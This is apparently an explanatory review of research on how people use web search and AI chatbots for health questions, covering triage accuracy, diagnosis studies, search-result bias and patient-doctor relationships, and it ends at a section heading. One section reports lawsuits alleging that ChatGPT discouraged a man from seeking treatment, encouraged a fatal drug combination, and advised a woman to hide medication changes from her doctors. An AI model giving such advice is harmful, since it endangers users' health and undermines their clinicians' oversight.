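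Economists have approached the question by looking for people who had better internet access for reasons unrelated to their health. In *How does searching for health information on the Internet affect individuals' demand for health care services?*, Agne Suziedelyte (2012) used differences in telecommunications regulation between US states and found that searching for health information led to more visits to health professionals. The method depends on these regulations having affected visits only by making it easier to search, which is hard to verify.

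In *Mums Go Online* (2022), Sofia Amaral-Garcia and colleagues studied births in England between 2000 and 2011, comparing mothers whose homes happened to get better or worse broadband for technical reasons. Those with better access were 2.5% more likely to have a cesarean section, and first-time mothers accounted for most of the difference. The researchers found no change in the health of mothers or babies, but costs went up. They could not see what the mothers had read, so the extra cesareans may have resulted from good information, bad information or more confidence in asking.

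By contrast, *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026) cites a more recent finding by Heumann and Steinhubl (2025) that increases in searches for a symptom predicted fewer outpatient visits for the same complaint. Some people may have found an answer online and stayed home. But if appointments become hard to get, people will also search more and visit less, even if searching doesn't keep anyone away.

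These results don't necessarily conflict, because whether looking things up increases the use of care probably depends on what the person still has to decide. Someone with a cough can read about it, decide that it will pass, and skip an appointment. A pregnant woman is going to see a clinician whatever she reads, and reading may give her something to ask for.

Hua and colleagues cite a KFF poll in which 41% of people who used AI for health information said a major reason was to look something up before deciding whether to see a provider. It therefore matters how good a chatbot's triage advice is and whether people follow it.

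### People with chatbots against people with their usual sources

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) included the comparison group that Levine and Mehrotra's study lacked. Between August and October 2024, the researchers randomly assigned 1,298 UK adults to one of four groups. Three groups each used a different chatbot: OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3, or Command R+, which searches the web before answering. The comparison group used whatever they would normally use at home, which for most was a web search or their own knowledge.

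Each participant completed one or two of ten scenarios, giving 600 answers per group. In one scenario, a 20-year-old student gets a sudden, terrible headache at the cinema, which could mean bleeding around the brain. Three doctors wrote the scenarios and agreed on the right course of action for each, on a five-step scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms. Participants chose a course of action and named the conditions they had considered. The researchers counted a diagnosis as correct if it included at least one condition on the doctors' list.

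Bean and colleagues also gave the complete scenarios directly to the models. On average, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%.

| Group | Model alone names a relevant condition | Model mentions one in conversation with a participant | Model alone chooses the right action | Relevant conditions in each participant's answer, average (95% interval) |
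|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% | 0.42–0.54 |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% | 0.39–0.50 |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% | 0.34–0.43 |
| Usual sources | – | – | – | 0.55–0.67 |

The comparison group did clearly better than the chatbot users at diagnosis. Bean and colleagues understate this difference in their summary, where they describe chatbot users as no better than the comparison group. The comparison group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users. For example, if a third of chatbot users named one, about 47% of the comparison group would have done so. The comparison group was also more likely to name the serious conditions that a doctor would want to rule out.

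The groups did not differ significantly in where they would seek care. Overall, 43% of answers were correct, compared with the 20% expected from guessing. Participants in every group tended to underestimate how urgent the case was.

The experiment is an imperfect test of Google against ChatGPT, because people in the comparison group could rely on what they already knew, and some may have read an AI-written summary above their search results. The scenarios also described common conditions that many adults would recognize. The comparison group may have done better because people with a chatbot drew less on their own knowledge. The experiment can't confirm this, but it does show that, for these cases, giving people a capable chatbot led to worse diagnoses than leaving them to their usual methods.

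### Where the right answer got lost

To find out why users did not benefit from the chatbots' ability, Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the participant's first message left out necessary information. Seven of those 16 participants mentioned more symptoms later, sometimes in reply to a question from the model. Participants had the whole case in writing, whereas a real patient has to work out which sensations and past illnesses are relevant, and could easily leave out more.

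The chatbots then mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, but only 34.0% of these were on the doctors' list. In two conversations, a model began with a correct answer and added wrong ones as the participant supplied details. In another, a model gave too much weight to a passing mention of Saudi Arabia. Small differences in wording could also lead to very different advice. Two people described the sudden headache in very similar terms, and the chatbot told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

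Finally, participants chose among the chatbots' suggestions little better than chance. They listed an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were correct, while picking at random from the conditions the chatbots had mentioned would have given about 34%. Some had narrowed the conversation by asking, for example, whether the symptoms could be related to stress. One explained a choice by saying that "the AI seemed pretty confident."

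Breda and colleagues, who built the Google chatbot described below, attribute the drop in performance largely to the incomplete information that users provided. Bean and colleagues' figures suggest that this explains less than half of the drop. A relevant condition came up in about 69% of conversations, compared with 95% when the models had the full case, a loss of 26 percentage points. The figure fell by at least another 34 points between the conversations and the participants' final answers, so about half of the right suggestions shown to participants were missing from their answers.

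Part of this second loss may come from the scoring, because someone who lists one condition has fewer chances of a match than a model that mentions several. But chatbot users also did worse than the comparison group, whose answers the researchers scored the same way.

Researchers could not have discovered these problems by testing the models alone. Bean and colleagues repeated the experiment with language models playing the patients, and these simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases. How well the simulated patients did on a scenario was also unrelated to how well real people did on it. A chatbot's score on a test without human users is therefore weak evidence about what its users will conclude.

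### Would newer models do better?

The three chatbots date from 2024, and current models are far more capable. OpenAI retired GPT-4o in February 2026, according to Engadget's *Family sues OpenAI, alleging ChatGPT advice led to accidental overdose* (2026). Bean and colleagues expected newer models to score higher on medical tests but were unsure whether their users would benefit.

More medical knowledge would not improve diagnosis much, because the older models already named a relevant condition 95% of the time when they had the facts. Models would have to get better at drawing the facts out of users and presenting the answer in a form they can use. Better medical judgment could directly improve triage, however, because a participant who followed the older models' advice perfectly would still have chosen the wrong level of care in more than four cases out of ten.

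### Chatbots that ask before they answer

In *Towards Better Health Conversations* (October 2025), Google researchers tested whether a chatbot can get more information out of people by asking for it. The experiments involved 163 people with their own health questions. The first compared a version that answered immediately with one that asked questions for at least four turns before answering, and eight of ten participants preferred the one that asked questions. One said that being asked for the right details was easier than guessing how much to tell.

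Whether people answered the chatbot's questions depended on where it put them. In the second experiment, the chatbot scattered its questions through long answers or left them to the end, and only one of ten participants answered any directly. Some had not noticed the questions, and others took them as rhetorical questions to think about. The researchers then moved the chatbot's current best answer into a separate column, so that only the questions appeared in the conversation.

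In the final experiment, 130 people tried both this version and an ordinary Gemini model, in random order. 90% of the ordinary model's first replies contained no questions, while 88% of the redesigned one's contained at least one specific question. People with symptoms had longer conversations with the redesigned chatbot, about five turns compared with just over three, and found it more helpful and better suited to their situation. But they showed no clear preference for which one to use next time. The researchers changed the layout and the model's behavior together, so they could not tell which made the difference. They also did not check whether people reached more accurate conclusions with the redesigned chatbot.

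Breda and colleagues studied the accuracy of SymptomAI, a research chatbot that Google offered to US users of its Fitbit app from June 2025 to April 2026. The 13,917 people who completed at least one conversation about their own symptoms were randomly assigned to five versions. One let the user lead the conversation, as ordinary chatbots do. Two asked the questions that medical students learn to ask, such as when the pain began and what makes it worse. The other two chose their own questions.

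The researchers checked the chatbot's diagnoses for the 1,228 people who reported a diagnosis from a clinician. They counted the chatbot as correct if its five most likely diagnoses included the clinician's. The versions that asked questions were on average about 28% more accurate than the one that let users lead. Versions that asked standard medical questions were correct 77.5% of the time, and those that generated their own questions were correct 72.1% of the time, a gap that could be due to chance.

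This result makes it harder to blame the omissions in Bean and colleagues' experiment on carelessness by people paid to play a patient. The Fitbit users were unpaid and described their own symptoms, and the chatbot still did much better when it asked them questions. Hua and colleagues found that when a question was needed, 11 models mostly failed to make asking it their main action, which suggests that most people aren't yet getting this benefit.

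Breda and colleagues also found that SymptomAI's lists were more accurate than those of doctors who read the same conversations. But the doctors could not ask questions, so this compares how well each interprets a transcript and is weaker evidence of who would do better with a patient. The reported diagnoses also have weaknesses, because fewer than one in ten users supplied one and some had received theirs before they talked to the chatbot. A person who already knows she has gout may describe her foot in a way that makes gout easy to guess.

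Breda and colleagues also measured the accuracy of the chatbot, SymptomAI, and not what users came to believe. Even when its list of five possibilities includes the right one, the user still has to pick it out, and Bean and colleagues' participants did little better than chance when choosing from about two. A chatbot that asks questions first should make fewer errors because of missing facts, but neither Google study shows whether the questions also help people choose among the answers.

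### How soon to see a doctor

The most widely discussed triage test of 2026 examined ChatGPT Health. Ashwin Ramaswamy and colleagues at Mount Sinai, a New York hospital system, wrote 60 cases ranging from minor complaints to emergencies and had three doctors decide how urgent each was (Mount Sinai, *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage*, 2026). They gave ChatGPT Health 16 versions of each case, changing details such as the patient's race, whether someone played down the symptoms, and whether the patient had insurance.

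ChatGPT Health handled textbook emergencies such as strokes well, but it recommended too little urgency in more than half of the responses to cases that the doctors judged to need emergency care. In one asthma case, it mentioned early signs of respiratory failure and still advised waiting. Hua and colleagues also cite a figure of 64.8% for how often it recommended more than home care when home care was enough. That figure includes suggestions to make a routine appointment.

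Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, examined the source of the emergency figure of 51.6%, or 33 errors in 64 responses. The emergency department was the only acceptable answer in just four of the 60 cases, and the 64 responses came from 16 versions of each of those four. Two described an asthma attack and two described diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous buildup of acids in the blood when the body lacks insulin. The asthma cases accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. Ramaswamy's team had also required the chatbot to choose one of four letters and forbidden it to ask questions.

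Fraile Navarro and colleagues gave the same cases to six newer models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in three formats: the original prompt, a rewrite in a patient's own words that allowed a free answer, and the same rewrite that required a one-letter answer. Each model answered each case twice. The table gives the number of responses, out of 12, that recommended the emergency department. Where two numbers appear, the two language models that scored the free answers disagreed.

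| Case | Original prompt | Patient's words, free answer | Patient's words, one letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ketoacidosis, with lab results | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Ketoacidosis, symptoms only | 12 | 3 or 6 | 12 |
| Asthma, with measurements | 12 | 7 or 8 | 12 |
| Asthma, symptoms only | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Share with too little urgency | 16.7% | 50.0% | 20.8% |

The error rate tripled when the models could answer freely, although the medical facts were the same. But in an earlier experiment with a different asthma case, GPT-5.2 did better when it answered freely, so neither format reliably produces better results. GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care all 25 times in its own words, but only 4 times out of 25 when it had to choose a lettered option.

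The scoring made most of the apparent errors in the free answers look more alarming than they were. In the ketoacidosis case without lab results, the models typically told the patient to check her blood sugar and ketones immediately, see someone that day, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or she could not take them. The scorers looked only at the main recommendation and recorded this as care within 24 to 48 hours. A physician who reviewed a small sample of answers rated 20 of 23 as safe, and disagreed with the original doctors about how urgent some of the cases were.

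None of this shows that ChatGPT Health is safe, because Fraile Navarro and colleagues could not test it. OpenAI did not offer it in their region. In the original data, ChatGPT Health recommended waiting in 15 of the 16 versions of the asthma case without measurements. But the 51.6% figure comes from only two illnesses, tested under unusual instructions, so it is a poor estimate of how often the product fails people in emergencies.

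About 60% of the free answers made the decision depend on something the patient had to check or report, such as a fever or a blood sugar reading. A nurse on a telephone line gives similar advice, but she can wait for the reply. A chatbot user who closes the app after the first answer has to apply the conditions herself. In Bean and colleagues' experiment, people did poorly at this kind of step, where they had to turn a set of possibilities into a decision.

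*Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) shows the opposite weakness in three OpenAI models, GPT-4o, GPT-5 and GPT-5.4. All three recognized all 28 emergencies, but they got only 42 to 46% of the 112 total cases right, because they usually rated the milder ones as too urgent. A model that sends nearly everyone to the hospital will not miss an emergency, but its advice is of little use to someone deciding whether to go, and people who notice that may stop following it.

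### When people act on the answer

In 2026, several plaintiffs sued OpenAI, alleging that people were harmed by relying on ChatGPT's medical advice. The courts have not established that these allegations are true. Scott Winters, a former pastor in Florida, alleges that ChatGPT discouraged him from seeking treatment before a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs, nearly killed him (CBS News, *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims*, 2026). OpenAI says its chatbot is not meant to replace medical professionals.

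The other two cases involve drugs. The parents of Sam Nelson, who died at 19 in May 2025, allege that ChatGPT encouraged him to take Xanax for nausea caused by kratom, an herbal product with opioid-like effects. They say the combination of Xanax, kratom and alcohol killed him, according to Insurance Journal's *California Suit Claims OpenAI Chatbot Gave Advice That Led to Fatal Overdose* (2026). The parents of Bowen Wan, a software engineer with epilepsy who died in February 2026, allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing her anti-seizure medication, as Law360 reported in *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* (2026). They also say it advised her to hide the changes from her doctors, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Sued By Parents Of Amazon Engineer With Epilepsy Who Died* (2026).

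Lawsuits can't show how often such harm occurs, since people whom a chatbot helped have no reason to sue. If the allegations are accurate, Winters, Nelson and Wan received bad advice and followed it, whereas Bean and colleagues' participants often had a correct suggestion and did not use it. The Nelson and Wan cases also concern what to take and how much, which none of the experiments described here tested. A long series of exchanges about a drug schedule gives a chatbot many more chances to influence someone than a single question about a headache.

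### Why good information was not enough

With both tools, people had access to good information but often made poor decisions. Levine and Mehrotra's participants could open any medical site on the web, and most kept their initial diagnosis. Bean and colleagues' participants were shown a relevant condition in about two thirds of conversations, but left about half of those suggestions out of their answers. These results suggest that the work of finding and comparing pages, which a chatbot removes, was not the main obstacle to good decisions.

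Bean and colleagues did not ask participants what they thought before the conversation, so we can't tell from their results whether chatbot users also anchored on their first answer. Someone who asks whether her headache could be stress, reads that bleeding is also possible, and writes down "stress" may have been unable to judge between the two, or she may have decided before she typed anything.

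These explanations imply different improvements. If people cannot judge between suggestions, a chatbot could help by naming the most likely cause, explaining why it is likely, and stating one clear next step. If they have already made up their minds, a clearer answer will help less, and the chatbot would need to ask what they suspect and respond to that directly. But asking would also give it more chances to agree with a wrong guess.

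## How did search results change what people believed about illnesses and treatments?

People also search the web to find out whether a treatment works or a vaccine is safe. These questions often have a known answer, so researchers can test whether searching brings people closer to it. In the experiments, results pages that were mostly correct made people's answers much more accurate, and pages that were mostly wrong made them less accurate than if people had not searched. But people who already had an opinion usually changed it only a little, and searching tended to make people surer of their answers whether or not they were right.

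### When most of the results are wrong

Wei Zexi, a 21-year-old Chinese student, died of a rare cancer in April 2016. His family had reportedly spent 200,000 yuan, about $30,000, on an experimental treatment at a hospital he had found through the search engine Baidu, apparently from an advertisement. A friend who could use Google outside China later told him there was no scientific evidence for the treatment. *The Positive and Negative Influence of Search Results on People's Decisions* (Pogacar, Ghenai and colleagues, 2017) describes his case and tests how far search results can mislead people about treatments.

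In one study, sixty university students judged whether each of ten treatments, including melatonin for jet lag and cinnamon for diabetes, was helpful, unhelpful or still uncertain. According to Cochrane reviews, which pool the clinical evidence on a treatment, five of the ten worked and five did not. The students judged two of the treatments unaided. For each of the other eight, they saw a page of ten search results and could open as many as they liked, but they couldn't enter a new query. On half of these pages, eight results supported the correct answer and two supported a wrong one. On the other half, the proportions were reversed.

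| Results shown | Correct answers | Answers opposite to the truth |
|---|---|---|
| None | 43% | 20% |
| Eight correct, with a correct one first | 70% | 6% |
| Eight correct, with two wrong ones first | 59% | 13% |
| Eight wrong, with a correct one first | 23% | 35% |
| Eight wrong, with two wrong ones first | 23% | 41% |

The remaining answers were "uncertain," which was always wrong in this test. Random guessing among the three options would be right a third of the time, so students who saw mostly wrong results did worse than chance. Two of their ten results supported the correct answer, and one of those was always among the top three.

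Across both kinds of page, people answered correctly 65% of the time when the results were mostly correct and 23% of the time when they were mostly wrong. If these figures held generally, people would do better by searching than by answering unaided only if the engine returned mostly correct results for at least 48% of questions. An engine that rarely makes errors would easily meet that threshold, but it would be hard to meet for questions about ineffective treatments that many websites promote.

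Knowing about a treatment gave students some protection against wrong search results. After seeing mostly wrong results, students answered correctly 34% of the time when they knew the treatment well and 20% of the time when they did not. But even the better-informed students did no better than students who saw no results. When asked whether cinnamon helps diabetes, half of the 12 students who saw no results correctly said it did not, compared with none of the 24 who saw mostly wrong results.

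Pogacar and colleagues cite work by Ryen White and Hassan on a major search engine. On average, 81% of the top ten results for a query about a treatment indicated that it helped, 12% were inconclusive, and 7% indicated that it did not. So for treatments that don't work, the experiment's misleading results pages may have resembled real ones. But half of its misleading pages were about treatments that do work, and a real search engine would rarely return eight results out of ten indicating that such a treatment doesn't help. The experiment shows how strongly a biased page can influence people, but they probably see such pages less often than its participants did.

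### Vaccination and the missing middle

In *The Impact of Search Engine Selection and Sorting Criteria on Vaccination Beliefs* (2014), Allam, Schulz and Nakamoto let people write their own queries but secretly controlled which sites the engine could return. In the first experiment, 39 American students spent ten minutes looking up information about vaccination. One group used ordinary Google, another used a version limited to health agencies and sites certified for quality, and a third used a version limited to 88 antivaccination sites.

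Only the group that saw high-quality sites scored higher afterwards on a knowledge test of 14 true-or-false questions. Students who saw only antivaccination sites became more worried about side effects in adults and more inclined to think that vaccinations do more harm than good. Allam and colleagues tested 15 attitudes in each of three groups and found four significant changes, all in the expected direction. About two of the 45 tests would have come out significant by chance, so the evidence that attitudes changed is suggestive but weak.

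The second experiment was larger, with 197 people recruited online in late 2012. Some used ordinary Google, and the others used one of five versions in which 0, 4, 6, 8 or 10 of every ten results came from antivaccination sites. People who saw no antivaccination sites were less afraid of side effects than every other group, including those using ordinary Google. But fear was about as high in the group with four antivaccination results out of ten as in the group with ten.

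Allam and colleagues conclude that support for vaccination grows only when opposing views are absent, which would mean that a page giving both sides does nearly as much damage as one giving only the wrong side. But their experiment can't separate the effect of the mix of results from the effect of their order, because the software always placed the antivaccination results at the top. A person in the group with four such results saw four antivaccination sites before reaching a health agency's site, and may never have scrolled that far.

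The same problem affects their finding about which pages people opened. In the group shown four antivaccination results out of ten, 52% of the pages people opened were antivaccination. Allam and colleagues suggest that these sites looked more interesting, but people also tend to open whatever is at the top, which would explain the figure just as well.

Participants could mark each page with a like or a dislike. About 82% of the ratings for high-quality pages were likes, compared with 65% for antivaccination pages, so people noticed some difference in quality. But their ratings of the information's quality were almost unrelated to their attitudes afterwards. Asking users whether they found an answer trustworthy may therefore be a poor way to measure how much it influenced them.

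### How much the order matters

The best-known experiments on the order of search results concern elections. In *The search engine manipulation effect (SEME) and its possible impact* (2015), Epstein and Robertson ran five randomized experiments with 4,556 undecided voters in the United States and India. Rankings that favored one candidate shifted voting preferences by 20% or more, and the researchers could disguise the bias so that people showed no awareness of it. In *Suppressing the Search Engine Manipulation Effect (SEME)* (2018), Epstein, Robertson and colleagues repeated the test with 3,600 people in 39 countries and found a shift of 39%, which they attribute largely to the order of the results.

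Epstein and Robertson also argue that biased rankings could decide a close election. They multiply the share of voters who are undecided and online by the share of those voters whom rankings can influence. If a tenth of voters were undecided and online, and rankings moved a fifth of them, 2% of all votes would change. This estimate holds only if the effect of one search lasts until election day and news, advertising and friends don't cancel it out. Epstein and Robertson also co-wrote the replication, so it is less independent than its size suggests.

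For health beliefs, the choice of participants is the bigger limitation. Epstein and Robertson studied people who had not made up their minds. Someone who has never thought about whether insoles help back pain is also undecided, but a parent who has refused vaccines for years is not.

Pogacar and colleagues found a much weaker effect of order. When most of the results were correct, students were right 70% of the time if the first result was correct and 59% of the time if the first two were wrong, a gap that could be due to chance. When most of the results were wrong, the position of the first correct one made no difference to accuracy. The position may have affected how often students chose the opposite of the truth, but that effect fell just short of statistical significance.

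These findings are compatible because the experiments changed the order by very different amounts. Pogacar's health experiment moved the first correct result by two places and shuffled most of the rest, while a ranking that favors one candidate throughout changes everything a person sees near the top. With only 60 students, the health experiment could also have missed a moderate effect. Order probably matters most when it determines which side people see at all, and less when both sides appear among the first few results.

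### What searchers already believed

Pogacar's study did not ask students what they believed before they searched, because anyone who then changed their answer would have had to admit to the researchers that they had been wrong. White's *Belief Dynamics in Web Search* measured beliefs before and after each search, using yes-or-no medical questions such as whether congestive heart failure is a heart attack. It found that searching changed people's prior beliefs only slightly.

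White and Horvitz, in *Belief Dynamics and Biases in Web Search* (2015), then studied beliefs about treatments in more detail. They took 201 questions people had typed into Bing, such as whether probiotics help colitis, and matched each to a Cochrane review. A third of the treatments worked, a third did not, and for a third the evidence was inconclusive. Participants first rated the chance that a treatment worked, from 0 to 100, and their confidence. They then saw Bing's actual results, rated the treatment again after each page they opened, and gave a final rating.

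About two thirds of the 1,890 searches changed the person's rating, but two thirds of those changes were 20 points or less. People with extreme views changed their ratings least. Of the searches that began with a rating of 0, 85% also ended at 0, and 73% of those that began at 100 ended at 100. People who were more confident beforehand changed their minds less.

Searchers also showed confirmation bias, which is people's preference for information that supports what they already think. People who thought a treatment worked made 75% of their clicks on results that supported it, while people who thought it didn't work made 61% of their clicks on results against it. Both groups spent about 40 seconds on a page that agreed with them and 30 seconds on one that disagreed.

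Beliefs barely moved in this study, whereas Pogacar and colleagues found large shifts. One reason is that eight results in Pogacar's experiment pointed the same way, while Bing's results were more mixed. Another may be that people anchored on a written first answer, as in Levine and Mehrotra's study of self-diagnosis. The studies also used different scales. Someone who moves from 60 to 75 on a 100-point scale has changed her mind only slightly, but she might switch from "uncertain" to "helpful" if those were the choices. Small adjustments like this can therefore appear as many changed decisions in a study with a few fixed answers.

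### The lean toward "it works"

People's ratings of how convinced they were that the treatment worked rose in 53% of searches and fell in 17%. Bing's results also favored the treatments, so White and Horvitz ran a second experiment to test whether the results alone caused the shift. For 40 treatments, they built pages with five results in favor and five against, in random order.

With balanced results, people still moved mostly toward believing in the treatment. Their ratings rose in 43% of searches and fell in 25%, a gap of 18 percentage points. The gap was 36 points with Bing's own results, which suggests that the engine accounted for about half of the shift and the searchers for the rest. This split is rough because the two experiments used different people and different sets of treatments.

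The next table shows average ratings in searches where people opened results, grouped by what they thought beforehand.

| Belief before searching | Bing's results: before → after | Balanced results: before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Does not help (below 30) | 13 → 49 | 12 → 39 |
| Unsure (30 to 70) | 52 → 66 | 53 → 60 |
| Helps (above 70) | 87 → 81 | 87 → 81 |

On the balanced pages, doubters' ratings rose by 27 points and believers' fell by about 6, though both groups had equal amounts of evidence against their view. Some movement toward the middle would happen without any search, since people who give an extreme rating often give a milder one when asked again, but that can't explain why the doubters moved so much further.

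*Belief Dynamics and Biases in Web Search* summarizes White's earlier work on yes-or-no medical questions, including *Beliefs and Biases in Web Search* (2013), as showing that people favor results that answer "yes" even when "yes" and "no" are equally often correct. Pogacar and colleagues report that in White's later experiments, when he ranked all the results for the correct answer above all the others, people reached 74.9% accuracy if that answer was "yes" but only 63.1% if it was "no."

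Searchers' preference for pages that favor a treatment and the search engine's bias toward those pages can reinforce each other. A person who hopes garlic will cure her cold types "does garlic help colds," and the word "help" matches pages that recommend garlic. When she clicks on one, her click may move it up the list for the next person who hopes garlic works, as with frightening pages about symptoms. White and Hassan identified the wording of queries, people's clicks, and the larger number of favorable pages on the web as causes of the engine's bias. Neither experiment followed this cycle over time, so the size of its effect is unknown.

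Expecting a treatment to work is also a sensible guess for someone who knows nothing else about it. Before White and Horvitz balanced their questions, 45.5% of the Cochrane reviews that matched real searches found that the treatment helped or might help, and 26.9% found that it did not or might not. The experiment used equal numbers of each, which made the guess less accurate. The guess does harm when people keep believing in a treatment that doesn't work, especially if they delay one that does.

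### More confident, but no more accurate

In White and Horvitz's research, people were more confident in their beliefs after searching, whatever those beliefs were, but no more likely to be right. Their beliefs were correct before 35.6% of searches, about what random guessing would give, and changed from right to wrong about as often as from wrong to right.

Net change is the shift in the group's average belief, and gross change is the share of people whose belief moved in either direction. In this study, the net change in accuracy was close to zero even though most people's ratings moved. Searching helped some people and misled about as many, so the changes roughly cancelled out in the average, as can also happen with anxiety.

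The results people saw explain much of this. Bing's top result was correct for only 34.1% of the questions. Summaries of the relevant Cochrane reviews were free online but did not appear among the top results. In about 60% of searches, participants opened no page and based their answer on the titles and short extracts. When they did open a page, they were more likely to change their minds if its strongest evidence was in the top half.

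People who opened more pages changed their ratings more, by an average of 26 points after three or more pages and 17 points after none. In Pogacar's experiment, students who answered correctly had opened slightly more results, an average of 3.7 compared with 3.0 for those who chose the opposite of the correct answer. The students decided how many pages to open, and those who read more may have been more careful or more interested to begin with, so this difference doesn't establish that reading more protects people.

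White and Horvitz's participants also had no personal stake in the answers. They were paid workers who answered an average of 30 questions each, which probably explains some of the quick, shallow searching. A patient deciding about surgery would presumably read more, but she would also hope more strongly for a particular answer.

### Searching to check a doubtful claim

Teachers and fact-checkers often advise people to look up a suspicious story before believing it. Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues tested this advice in five experiments on recent news, reported in *Online Searches to Evaluate Misinformation Can Increase its Perceived Veracity* (2023). In one comparison of 3,006 people, those encouraged to search were 19% more likely to rate a false story as true than those who did not search, according to Scimex's *Fact checking fake news may make you believe it*. This is a relative increase,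 so if 30 people in 100 would have believed a story without searching, about 36 would after searching.

The effect was concentrated among people whose searches returned low-quality sources, so searching seems to do harm mainly by exposing people to those sources. There may be few reliable pages about a story that appeared yesterday, and searching for the words of its headline brings up sites that repeat it. But the researchers did not assign people to good or bad results. The people who got bad results may have searched differently or been more inclined to believe the story, and either would produce the same pattern.

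Searching also raised belief in some true stories. Aslett and colleagues found this consistently for true news from low-quality sources, but not for true news from mainstream ones. Finding any page that repeats an unfamiliar claim may make the claim more believable. If so, searching makes people more willing to accept stories, true or false, from sources they would otherwise have doubted.

*COVID-19 misinformation on YouTube* found that people trusted misleading videos about the disease less after searching the web. The 104 participants' average rating of the content's credibility fell from 2.2 to 1.9, about a third of the usual spread between people, and they also rated the speakers as less credible. They had already found the videos hard to believe. The researchers compared ratings from before and after the search, so some of the drop could come from having more time to think.

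The age of the claims probably explains much of the difference. By the time most people searched for information about COVID-19, health agencies and news organizations had covered it extensively, so a search was likely to turn up a correction. Long-standing questions about vaccines or common drugs should resemble this case, while a rumor about a new outbreak or a newly promoted supplement should resemble the breaking news Aslett studied. Researchers would need to test old and new health claims side by side to confirm this.

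### What changes when a chatbot writes the answer

Most of the errors in these studies came from the search results. People believed wrong things about cinnamon because the page they read was wrong, and White and Horvitz's participants never saw the reviews that would have answered their questions. A chatbot that finds the relevant review and reports its conclusion removes this problem, even for people who would not have opened a page, as in most of White and Horvitz's searches.

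Comparisons of answer quality support this expectation, but the available figures are old. Ren and Sun (2026), in *Comparing large language models and search engine responses to common orthodontic questions*, put 45 questions to five language models and three search engines in December 2024. Experts gave a median quality score of 4.00 to the models' answers and 3.50 to the search engines'. Current models are much more capable, so the gap has probably grown. But Bean and colleagues' experiment on diagnosis showed that good answers from a model don't guarantee that its users reach good conclusions.

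Chatbots could share search engines' bias toward saying that treatments work. Language models are trained partly on the same web pages that biased search results, and users will still ask whether garlic helps colds rather than whether it is useless. Training a model to weigh medical evidence may overcome both influences. Testing this requires questions about both effective and ineffective treatments, because a chatbot that always said "yes" would score well if most of the treatments worked.

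A wrong answer may also do more harm in a chatbot than on a results page. Even the worst pages in Pogacar's experiment contained two correct results, and although few students benefited from them, 23% still reached the right answer. If a chatbot presents only the wrong view, a user who knows nothing about the treatment has no reason to doubt it. For recent claims, the risk depends on whether the chatbot looks for new sources and how it responds when it finds only pages spreading the rumor. Unlike a search engine, which has to show some results, a chatbot can tell the user that no reliable evidence exists yet.

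## What happens between patients and clinicians when patients look things up first?

Many people see a clinician after looking something up. The clinician may confirm or correct what they read, or never hear about it. As the web spread, researchers expected these searches to change medical visits in one of two ways. Informed patients might understand their options better and share in decisions that doctors had been making for them. Or they might distrust their doctors, argue with them and go elsewhere. *Internet Health Information Seeking and the Patient-Physician Relationship* (Tan and Goonawardene, 2017) lists the fears that patients might seek a second opinion, change doctors, alter their treatment, or medicate themselves on a website's advice.

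Studies of web searching mostly support the hopeful expectation, as long as patients mention what they found and doctors respond well. Researchers have measured much less about chatbots, and the most alarming claims about them rest on doctors' anecdotes and opinion polls.

### What patients said about searching the web

Tan and Goonawardene reviewed 18 studies published between 2003 and 2015. Seven were surveys, nine relied on interviews or focus groups, and two combined methods. They ranged from interviews with 15 British women deciding about hormone therapy to a national survey of 5,078 Americans. None randomly assigned people to search or not, and most recorded only the patients' accounts.

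Few patients in the surveys thought that searching had hurt their relationship with their doctor. Newnham and colleagues surveyed Australians newly diagnosed with cancer, and 40% said searching had made no difference to the relationship, 24% said it had helped and 8% said it had done damage. When Bianco and colleagues surveyed Italian adults, most reported no effect, 13.4% reported a positive one and 8.1% a negative one.

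AlGhamdi and Moussa got a more favorable result at an outpatient clinic in Saudi Arabia. Among patients who had searched before their visit, 72.5% discussed the results with the doctor. Of those, 71.7%, or about half of everyone who had searched, said it had helped the relationship.

In the interviews, patients said searching helped them follow the doctor's jargon, prepare questions, and fill in what the doctor had left out. Men with prostate cancer told the researcher Broom that knowing their treatment options let them negotiate with their specialists.

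Some of the fears also came true. Swiss patients and physicians described arguments over what online information meant, and some patients valued it above their doctor's expertise. Interviews with 32 patients can't show how common this is, and neither can surveys that recruit people in clinics, which miss anyone who has given up on doctors.

### When patients speak up and doctors listen

Searching helped most when patients discussed what they had found and the doctor was receptive. Hay and colleagues studied 120 rheumatology patients and found that both patients and physicians were more satisfied with appointments in which information from the patient's search came up, even if the patient didn't say it came from the internet.

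In a US telephone survey of 3,209 people by Murray and colleagues, bringing information to a visit tended to help if the doctor communicated well and did not seem challenged by it. Among patients who thought the doctor felt threatened, 49% were seriously dissatisfied with the visit, although only 4% believed the relationship had become worse. A 2006 review by M. McMullan described three ways that doctors respond. Some defend their authority, some go through the information with the patient, and some direct the patient to reliable websites.

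These results do not establish that talking about a search improves the relationship, because patients who already get along with their doctor may be more willing to mention what they read and may remember the doctor's reaction more kindly. In interviews with 26 people with schizophrenia or a related disorder, Schrank and colleagues found that those who had a good relationship with their doctor mostly judged the doctor's reaction as positive, even when it was evasive or openly critical.

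An experiment could separate the two explanations. Researchers could have doctors ask a randomly chosen half of their patients what they had looked up, then measure all the patients' trust in their doctors some weeks later. If the discussion itself builds trust, the patients who were asked should trust their doctors more than the others do, whatever the relationship was like before.

### Why patients keep quiet

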